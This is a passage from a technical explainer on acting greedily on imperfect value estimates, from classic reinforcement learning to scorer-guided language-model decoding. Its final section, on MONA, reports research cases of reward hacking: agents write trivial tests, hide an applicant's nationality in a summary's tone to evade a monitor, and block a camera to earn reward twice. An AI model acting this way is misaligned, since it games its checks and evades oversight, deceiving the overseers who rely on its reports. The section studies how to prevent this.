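(1−λ) · Q̂ + λ · (predicted cost + γ · blended score of the next step)

With λ = 0 the agent relies only on Q̂, and with λ = 1 it plans in the ordinary way. The tests used three simulated robot tasks, and the agent learned Q̂ as it went. In the first task, it had to swing up a pole on a cart, using a model that set the masses of both the cart and the pole to half their true values. With plans of 64 steps, a wide range of λ values performed better than ordinary planning with the wrong model. Performance was poor when λ was 0.95 or higher, where model errors accumulated, and it also began to drop when λ was below 0.6.

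The method even did better than planning with the correct model, but that planner had no value function and ignored everything beyond its last step. The planner did worse with 64 steps than with 32, because long plans are harder to optimise. In the hardest task, a robot hand with 24 joints had to turn a pen, and the model's values for the pen's mass, inertia and friction were too high. Blending raised the success rate by more than 30 percent over planning with the same wrong model. When the model's values were twice the true ones, blending could no longer match planning with the correct model.

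These experiments support combining the two sources of information, starting with a high λ and lowering it as Q̂ improves. They do not isolate the effect of lookahead on a fixed value function, because Q̂ was learning from the blended scores.

### Choosing at random between close actions

In the go-or-wait example, a greedy agent could wait forever and get a return of 0, while one that chooses between going and waiting with equal probability gets about 0.99. More generally, an agent that knows ε can choose at random among all actions whose Q̂ is within 2ε of the highest.

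The best action is always in this set, because errors of up to ε can put its score at most 2ε below any other. With n actions, the agent therefore takes it with probability at least 1/n at every step. But an action in the set may score 2ε below the highest, and errors can add another 2ε to the gap between its true value and the best action's. Randomising prevents the failure in the example, but it raises the largest possible loss per step from the greedy policy's 2ε to 4ε.

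A softmax policy doesn't need ε. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q̂(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Its average score is at most τ ln n below the highest score, so the loss is at most

(2ε + τ ln n)/(1−γ)

With two actions, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, randomness adds up to 0.69 to the bound.

The right temperature τ depends on the errors in Q̂. Suppose Q̂ is 0.05 too high for waiting and 0.05 too low for going. At τ = 0.01, the agent still waits 99.99 percent of the time and earns a return of only 0.012. At τ = 0.1, it earns 0.98, but the extra term in the bound grows to 6.9.

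Randomness lowers return substantially when one bad action has lasting effects. With the machine that careless use can break, a greedy agent that knows Q* exactly gets the full return of 100. The action gap is only 0.99, so a softmax agent that also knows Q* but uses τ = 1 is careless 27 percent of the time and gets only 79. But errors of 0.5 can mislead the greedy agent, so a designer who expects errors of that size might well choose a temperature like this. Random choice is safest where the agent can correct a wrong action on the next step.

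### Improving a policy that already works

A designer often already has a working policy π, such as a hand-written controller. The agent can estimate V^π, the value of that policy, and act greedily on the estimate. If the estimate is exact, the new policy is at least as good as π in every state. Rawat contrasts this with lookahead from an arbitrary value function, which is not guaranteed to improve on any particular policy.

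If V̂ is within ε of V^π, then Kakade and Langford cite the guarantee

V^π̂(s) ≥ V^π(s) − 2γε/(1−γ)

This is the previous section's limit on how much a policy can worsen between two rounds of approximate policy iteration. The formula is the same as in Singh and Yee's theorem, but ε now measures error relative to V^π instead of V*, and the new policy is compared with π instead of an optimal policy. The agent can measure V^π by trying out π, whereas V* requires knowing the best possible behaviour. However, the guarantee only limits how far the new policy can fall below π, which may itself be far from optimal.

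Rollouts, which estimate returns by trying out π from the agent's current state, can make ε small where it matters. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) uses the fact that these estimates are needed only in states the agent visits. Returns between 0 and 100 have a standard deviation of at most 50, so reducing the typical error to 0.5 can take up to 10,000 rollouts for each action.

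Even a small value error can turn a good policy into a useless one. In the go-or-wait example, if π always goes, the same overestimate of about one percent makes the greedy agent lose everything π would have earned.

### Changing the policy in small steps

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration limits this damage by having the agent follow the greedy policy π′ with probability β at each step and the old policy π otherwise.

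In the go-or-wait example, moving a fraction β = 0.1 of the way towards a policy that always waits reduces the return by 0.001, while switching fully reduces it by 1. In the machine example, the same partial step from careful to careless use reduces the return by 9, while the full switch reduces it by about 50. Small steps therefore limit the loss even when mistakes are permanent, but by a smaller factor.

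To decide whether a step is worthwhile, let A be the average gain from taking one action of π′ and then returning to π, over the states that π visits. Let M be the largest such gain or loss in any single state. Kakade and Langford prove that the average value over the starting states changes by at least

(β/(1−γ)) · [ A − 2βγM/(1−γ(1−β)) ]

The first term is the gain measured over the states the old policy visits. The second accounts for the new policy reaching other states, where the actions of π′ may be bad. *Safe Policy Iteration* similarly explains that one policy's action values predict another's performance well if both visit similar states, as similar policies do.

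When β is small enough, the second term is smaller than A, and the policy improves even if π′ chooses badly in some states. But β may have to be tiny. With A = 0.1, M = 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula guarantees an improvement only if β is below about 0.0005, and the largest guaranteed gain is 0.0013, at β = 0.00026. For a full switch to π′, the formula allows a loss of up to 188.

In return, the final bound on the loss requires data only about the states an optimal policy visits. In Scherrer's version it is

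C(e + ρ)/(1−γ)²

Here e is the average shortfall of the last greedy step, ρ is an accuracy the designer chooses, and C compares the optimal policy's visits with the distribution of restart states.

The number of rounds is at most 72γV_max²/ρ², where V_max is the largest possible size of a return. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99, C = 1 and the greedy steps are perfect. To limit the loss to 100, half the range of possible returns, ρ must be 0.01, and the bound is then about 7 billion rounds. Scherrer calls the algorithm very slow as written, but reports that a fixed β such as 0.1 works well in practice.

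Small policy updates do not combine safely with longer lookahead. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a tightrope walker who starts near the rope. The walker reaches the goal by stepping onto the rope and walking confidently, falls if it hesitates on the rope, and earns 0 if it stays off. Suppose the old policy always hesitates, on or off the rope, so it never climbs on. An agent that looks far enough ahead finds the confident plan, which is optimal.

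Suppose the agent instead follows that plan with probability β at each step and the old policy otherwise. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling gives −c, the value of being on the rope is β − (1−β)c. With β = 0.5 and c = 3 that is −1, so the agent is worse off than if it had never climbed on. Efroni and colleagues prove that, for plans longer than one step, only a full switch is guaranteed to improve the policy in every MDP, even if the agent knows V^π exactly. By contrast, a partial step towards the one-step greedy policy never makes the policy worse when V^π is exact. The one-step agent would first learn to walk reliably on the rope, and only later to climb onto it.

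### Values that are consistently too low

A pessimistic value function can give a guarantee with no horizon factor. Suppose V̂ ≤ TV̂ in every state, so that applying T to V̂ never lowers a value. Let T_π̂ be the Bellman operator for the greedy policy π̂.

1. Because π̂ is greedy, T_π̂V̂ = TV̂, and therefore V̂ ≤ T_π̂V̂.
2. Raising the values that enter T_π̂ never lowers the result, so applying it repeatedly gives V̂ ≤ T_π̂V̂ ≤ T_π̂²V̂ ≤ …
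3. This sequence converges to V^π̂, so V̂ ≤ V^π̂.

From every state s, the greedy policy's expected return is at least V̂(s). Its loss from s is therefore at most V*(s) − V̂(s), the value error in that state, and errors in other states do not increase this bound. *Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for action values and uses it to build a learning algorithm.

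Keeping V̂ below V* everywhere is not enough to prevent large losses. The errors then lie between −ε and 0, so the span bound only limits the loss to γε/(1−γ), or 99ε at γ = 0.99. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives a similar guarantee for agents that cannot observe the state directly. If ε is instead the largest gap between an upper and a lower bound on the optimal values, acting greedily on either bound loses at most (2−γ)ε/(1−γ), or 101ε at the same γ.

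The two-state example that reaches the span bound shows the difference. Let staying in A give a reward of −0.99, and let V̂ be 0 in A and −1 in B. V* is 0 in both states, so V̂ is never too high, but staying and moving to B tie, so the agent may stay forever and lose 99. The condition fails in A, where TV̂ is −0.99 and V̂ is 0. Lowering V̂(A) to −0.99 makes the estimate less accurate, but the condition then holds. Staying now scores −1.97, so the agent moves to B, which is optimal.

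Any V̂ can be made to satisfy the condition V̂ ≤ TV̂ by subtracting a large enough constant. Lowering every value by c raises TV̂ − V̂ by (1−γ)c, so if V̂ exceeds TV̂ by at most δ, subtracting δ/(1−γ) is enough. This provides a guarantee but doesn't improve behaviour, because the greedy policy stays the same. At γ = 0.99 the values drop by 100δ, so the guarantee again includes the horizon factor 1/(1−γ).

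In the original three-state example, V̂ exceeds TV̂ by at most 0.085 and γ = 0.9, so the values have to drop by 0.085 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.85. This lowers the value of A to 10.00, which is exactly what the greedy policy earns from A. The guarantee could not be stronger for that policy, but the policy still earns 0.80 less than the optimal one.

To improve the behaviour, a designer has to find a V̂ that satisfies the condition and is close to V*. The condition has to hold in every state, including states missing from the data. A formula with few parameters may be unable to raise the value of one state without breaking the condition in another. V ≤ TV also poses a difficulty that the linear program for optimistic values avoids, because it requires only that some action in each state scores high enough, and a program would have to identify that action.

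Eshwar and colleagues avoid this choice by fixing the current policy while they update the estimate. Their constraint uses that policy's actions, so it is linear in the values. They start with an estimate low enough to satisfy the constraint. In each round, they look for the function that satisfies it and is farthest above the previous estimate, then switch to that function's greedy policy. The estimates never fall. A new policy may earn less than the previous one, but it always earns at least the current estimate.

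The algorithm's final estimate can still be far below V* if the formula is too limited to reduce the difference between the estimate and its one-step update. Eshwar and colleagues bound the loss for the final estimate by 2/(1−γ) times the largest such difference that remains.

For neural networks, penalties for violating the constraints, estimated from recorded transitions, replace the strict constraints. These penalties discourage overestimates but cannot rule them out. In experiments on inventory control and classic tasks such as balancing a pole, the estimates still stayed below the true returns, and the resulting policies matched or beat the standard methods. These tasks are small enough for the data to cover most of the relevant states, so the results give little indication of how low the estimates would have to be in a large problem with poor coverage.

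## What happens when a learned score guides a language model step by step?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token or a whole step of reasoning. The reward is 1 at the end if the finished answer is right, so the value of an unfinished answer is the chance that it ends up right. Many systems train a second model to estimate this chance, and its score serves as V̂.

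The greedy policy is then to keep the continuation with the highest score. *KARL* (2026) uses this policy for agents that search for information. At every step, the system samples several candidates and keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of success. A scorer built on a 4-billion-parameter model was enough to improve the agent's answers.

### What is different about text

Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the transitions are known and deterministic. Rewards come only at the end, so the value of an action equals the value of the text it produces, and acting on V̂ is the same as acting on Q̂. Answers have a finite length, so discounting is unnecessary.

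A text that only grows never returns to an earlier state, so it can't repeat the endless waiting of the go-or-wait example, but it can still grow without making progress. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a proof search that kept expanding a recurrence and never reached the key argument about primes and divisibility. Every step was correct, and the scorer checked only the correctness of individual steps.

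A language model also has far more actions to choose from, with tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours overrated candidates. Ordinary search never returns to a branch it has discarded, so if each round of selection has a 5 percent chance of discarding every good branch, the chance that at least one survives is 60 percent after 10 rounds and 21 percent after 30.

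The chance that an answer ends up right depends on how the rest is written. V*, the value under the best possible continuation, is 1 if any right completion exists and 0 otherwise. Most scorers do not estimate V*. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), for example, defines the value of a partial response as the probability that the base model's own completion is safe, which is V^π with the base model as the policy π.

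The relevant guarantee is therefore the one for improving an existing policy. With an exact score, greedy selection does at least as well as the base model on average. If every score is within ε of the truth, then by the finite-horizon argument it can do worse than the base model by at most 2Hε over H steps. For 30 reasoning steps and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.6, which is more than the success rate of a model that is right half the time.

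Some scorers, usually called process reward models, are trained to judge whether each step is correct. Their scores are not estimates of value, so these bounds don't apply unless the scores track the chance of success.

### An exact score can still mislead

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which greedy selection does badly even though the base model's values are exactly right. For example, answers might have 20 binary digits, with a base model that picks each digit at random. An answer that starts with 1 earns about 0.002 regardless of the other digits. An answer that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

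If the first digit is 0, the base model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of earning the reward, so the value is about 0.001. The greedy policy therefore starts with 1 and earns 0.002. This is slightly more than the base model's average of 0.0015, as guaranteed, but far below the best possible reward of 1.

Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scored branches at each step, fails too. For the first ten digits, every branch that starts with 1 outscores every branch that starts with 0, so even 512 branches are not enough.

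Choosing each digit at random, with probability proportional to its score, works much better here. The first digit is 0 a third of the time. Once the last ten digits begin, any digit other than 0 has a score of zero, so the sampler completes the answer correctly. Its average reward is at least 1/3. Rohatgi and colleagues add that in other problems beam search earns more than sampling.

### Small errors in a long answer

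Most of their paper concerns this kind of sampling. The target is the base model's distribution over answers, restricted to the correct ones, which preserves their variety. If the score is exact, a sampler can reach this target by choosing each token with probability proportional to its probability under the base model times the score of the resulting text.

The same procedure can miss the target badly when the score is slightly wrong. Suppose the base model picks the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and an answer is right if it contains no c. The target then uses a and b equally often. If the score is 10 percent too high whenever the latest letter is a, the sampler picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent, instead of 50 percent.

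This adds about 2.4 to the expected number of a's in an answer of 100 letters, or half a standard deviation. In an answer of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, so the sampler's answers hardly overlap with typical answers from the target. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for small errors, the distance between the two distributions grows at least as fast as ε√H, where ε is now the relative error, until it reaches a constant.

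However, no return is lost, because any text with a c scores zero and so every answer is still right. A greedy policy would write only a's and would also be right every time. Errors do accumulate in this example, but they reduce the variety of the answers.

In another of their examples, the reward does fall. Each letter is 0 or 1, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target picks 1 about 73 percent of the time. The score for a text is the correct value of that text without its latest letter, which is always within a factor of two of the correct value for the full text. Because the score doesn't depend on the latest letter, it can't help choose that letter, and the sampler picks 1 only half the time. For a greedy policy, all actions tie, and if the ties are broken badly it writes only 0s. The corridor estimate that gave both actions the same value failed for the same reason.

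These failures do not arise if the wrong score is the exact value function for some other reward. The errors at different steps are then consistent with one another, and the sampler's error does not grow with length. Training a network to predict each value separately does not by itself enforce this condition.

### Letting the search go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. It starts from an empty answer and repeats the following steps.

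1. With probability 1/2, leave the text unchanged. This is a technical device that makes the long-run behaviour settle down.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next token a weight equal to its base-model probability times the score of the extended text.
3. Give the deletion of the last token a weight equal to the score of the current text.
4. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

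After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm returns the text if it is complete and otherwise starts again.

If the scores are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to the score of the current text, so VGB is as likely to go back as forward. If the current text is scored too high relative to its continuations, VGB is more likely to go back than forward. Even the delayed score is therefore useful. With it, in the middle of an answer, VGB deletes the last token in 65 percent of its moves when that token is a 0, but in only 41 percent when it is a 1.

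The weights are also why errors in the middle of an answer do not bias the result. In the long run, VGB crosses the link between a text and the same text with one more token equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the base model's probability of the longer text times that text's score. A complete answer has only one link, back to the text without its last token, so the share of time VGB spends at that answer is proportional to its base-model probability times its own score. If the final score comes from an exact check, this is the target distribution. Errors in the other scores affect only how long the process takes.

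The main theorem assumes that the final check is exact and that the score of every partial answer is within a factor of 1+ε of its true value. VGB then gets close to the target in a number of steps proportional to H²(1+ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the scores can be off by a factor of two, this number is 16 times what it is for exact scores. VGB may need about H restarts to end on a complete answer, which brings the total to order H³ steps, although a modified version needs only order H².

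For 100 letters, H² is 10,000, whereas a sampler that never goes back takes 100 steps. Generating whole answers and discarding the wrong ones is infeasible in the three-letter example, because 100 random letters avoid c with a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

A second theorem requires no exact check and assumes only that the relative error is bounded on average over partial answers drawn from the target distribution. It guarantees that VGB gives most of the target's answers a reasonable share of probability, but the number of steps grows as H⁵. Bounding the average error over the base model's text would not be enough, because the target can concentrate on texts that the base model rarely writes.

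A small absolute error, the measure used in most bounds on policy loss, is not enough either. Suppose the only right answer is one string of 40 binary digits, and the base model guesses each digit at random. A score that is zero for every text of up to 20 digits is within one millionth of the base model's true value, yet it gives no guidance until the search has found the first 21 digits by luck. The same score is off by 1 from V*, which is 1 along the right path.

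The experiments used trained scorers and small models. In the three-letter task, VGB's answers stayed closer to the target than the forward-only sampler's, and its advantage grew with length. In a task where the score was informative only at some positions, VGB also found correct answers faster.

Another test used a small language model trained on balanced brackets, which had to complete an unusual opening of 16 round brackets. The alternatives to VGB included a greedy policy that chose the best-scored of up to 32 blocks of text. No setting of these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the correct spread of lengths more closely, with an error of 70 against 92, but did about equally well on two other measures.

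Most of these gains required more computation. The programs also stopped at the first complete answer, which is faster but can bias the result in a way the theorems do not cover. Most of the measurements are of the distribution of answers, so they test the theory of sampling more directly than the bounds on lost return.

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader class of random processes that can return to earlier states. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the approach to continuous outputs such as images and reports better planning with larger computing budgets. It also warns that scorer errors can slow the process and that guarantees for sampling do not automatically apply to searching for the single best output.

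### Guided search against repeated sampling

The simplest alternative to a scorer is to generate many complete answers independently. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this with beam search, using two 7-billion-parameter language models on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). One type of scorer estimated the chance of reaching the right final answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

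At every step, the search generated eight times as many candidates as it kept. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished answer was correct. The table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for one of the models. For the last two rows, the training data contained no problems at the tested level.

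| Problems | Value scorer, 1 answer | Value scorer, 32 answers | Step scorer, 1 answer | Step scorer, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
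| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search beat repeated sampling in every row with one answer but lost in every row with 32, even though it had generated about eight times as many steps. On MATH as a whole, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value scorer at four answers. On the easier GSM8K problems, it overtook search guided by the step scorer by 16 answers.

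To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed partial answers several times to see whether any completion was right. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches with the value scorer, at least one branch was promising at some step, but the scorer discarded all the promising ones. This happened most often when few candidates were promising. Generating more candidates did not help and sometimes made results worse.

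Choosing branches at random, with a preference for high scores, raised a promising branch's chance of surviving a round of selection by up to 12 percentage points. On MATH, a softmax temperature of 10 worked better than 0.1. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best-scored candidate at most 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as the worst, so the choice barely depends on the scores. Yu and colleagues tested the change only on individual rounds of selection, not in complete searches.

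This experiment resembles the setting of the theory but is only a loose test of it. The theory's greedy policy produces one answer, and guidance helped when the model produced one answer. The deficit at 32 answers arises because beam search concentrates on similar branches, while independent attempts differ. Variety raises coverage, but coverage translates into correct answers only if something, such as a proof checker, can recognise the right one. Yu and colleagues also did not measure the scorers' largest error, so nobody can compare the results with a bound.

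### When guidance holds up

Several papers from 2026 report gains from better scorers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model scored an agent's possible next actions. Increasing the number of candidates per step from one to nine steadily raised the success rate from 48.7 to 55.7 percent on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, and from 49.8 to 54.3 percent on Terminal-Bench, which uses command-line tasks. These are single-attempt success rates, so they agree with the first column of results above. They do not show what happens with hundreds of candidates.

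*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) compared scorers for agents that analyse data. Its own 4-billion-parameter scorer, DataPRM, did better than all the others under beam search at every budget tested. With a 72-billion-parameter scorer for mathematics, success fell from 33.6 to 30.9 percent as the budget grew, then recovered only to 32.4. A scorer's fit to the task evidently matters more than its size, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that search with the value scorer degraded more on unfamiliar problems.

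An unsuitable scorer can also be worse than none. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* describes a question that a majority vote among the base model's answers got right. The scorer gave higher scores to reasoning that confused the guide words in a dictionary with words of related meaning, and both methods that used the scorer gave the wrong answer. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

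*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves that as reasoning gets longer, partial answers that cannot succeed become more likely to receive a misleadingly high score. The paper's method accounts for this noise by choosing branches according to how well they hold up under plausible errors in the scores. It improved guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average without further training, and it beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings. Of the results in this section, this is the closest to the theory of selection among noisy values, although the scores are still judgements of steps.

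### Training on an overseer's judgement of the future

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses one-step optimisation to try to prevent reward hacking. An agent trained to maximise its return on flawed rewards may learn a sequence of actions that scores well in a way its designers would reject. MONA instead trains the agent to maximise only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The approval replaces the discounted V̂, and the agent learns to act greedily on it.

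The earlier guarantees for exact values also apply here, whether the approval equals the next state's optimal value or its value under an expert's policy. Farquhar and colleagues give no bound for inexact approval, but Singh and Yee's theorem would apply to it given the true rewards.

Two of the three environments used to test MONA had two steps and used a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In one, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests, so it earned a high measured reward but its programs did poorly on separate, reliable tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better.

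In the other experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it correctly only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent avoided the monitor's penalty by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent's performance did not change, and was about the best possible without that information.

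The third environment was a grid in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected this, so an agent that blocked the camera could earn the reward twice. Here Farquhar and colleagues could compute the value of the intended behaviour, so they used it as approval and added varying amounts of noise. With exact approval, optimising one step at a time gave the intended behaviour. With more noise, the agent had to optimise over more steps to complete the task, but if it optimised over too many, it learned to block the camera. Even with heavy noise, some intermediate number of steps let the agent complete the task without blocking the camera.

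This is the most direct test of the theory among these studies, because the values were known and the researchers controlled the errors. As in the bounds for lookahead, planning further ahead made errors in the final value less harmful. The useful horizon has an upper limit because the reward is flawed, which those bounds do not account for. The two-step tasks show little about how errors accumulate, but they show that incomplete approval can be good enough.

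More accurate approval can even be harmful, because a smaller value error helps only if the reward matches what the designer wants. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried computing the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and recording its reward. This predicts the measured return better than a judgement of the summary alone. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because this improved the copy's decisions.

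MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. The agent still has an incentive to choose actions that the overseer overrates, and it may learn to make actions look better than they are. The agent will also miss good strategies whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for future agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.
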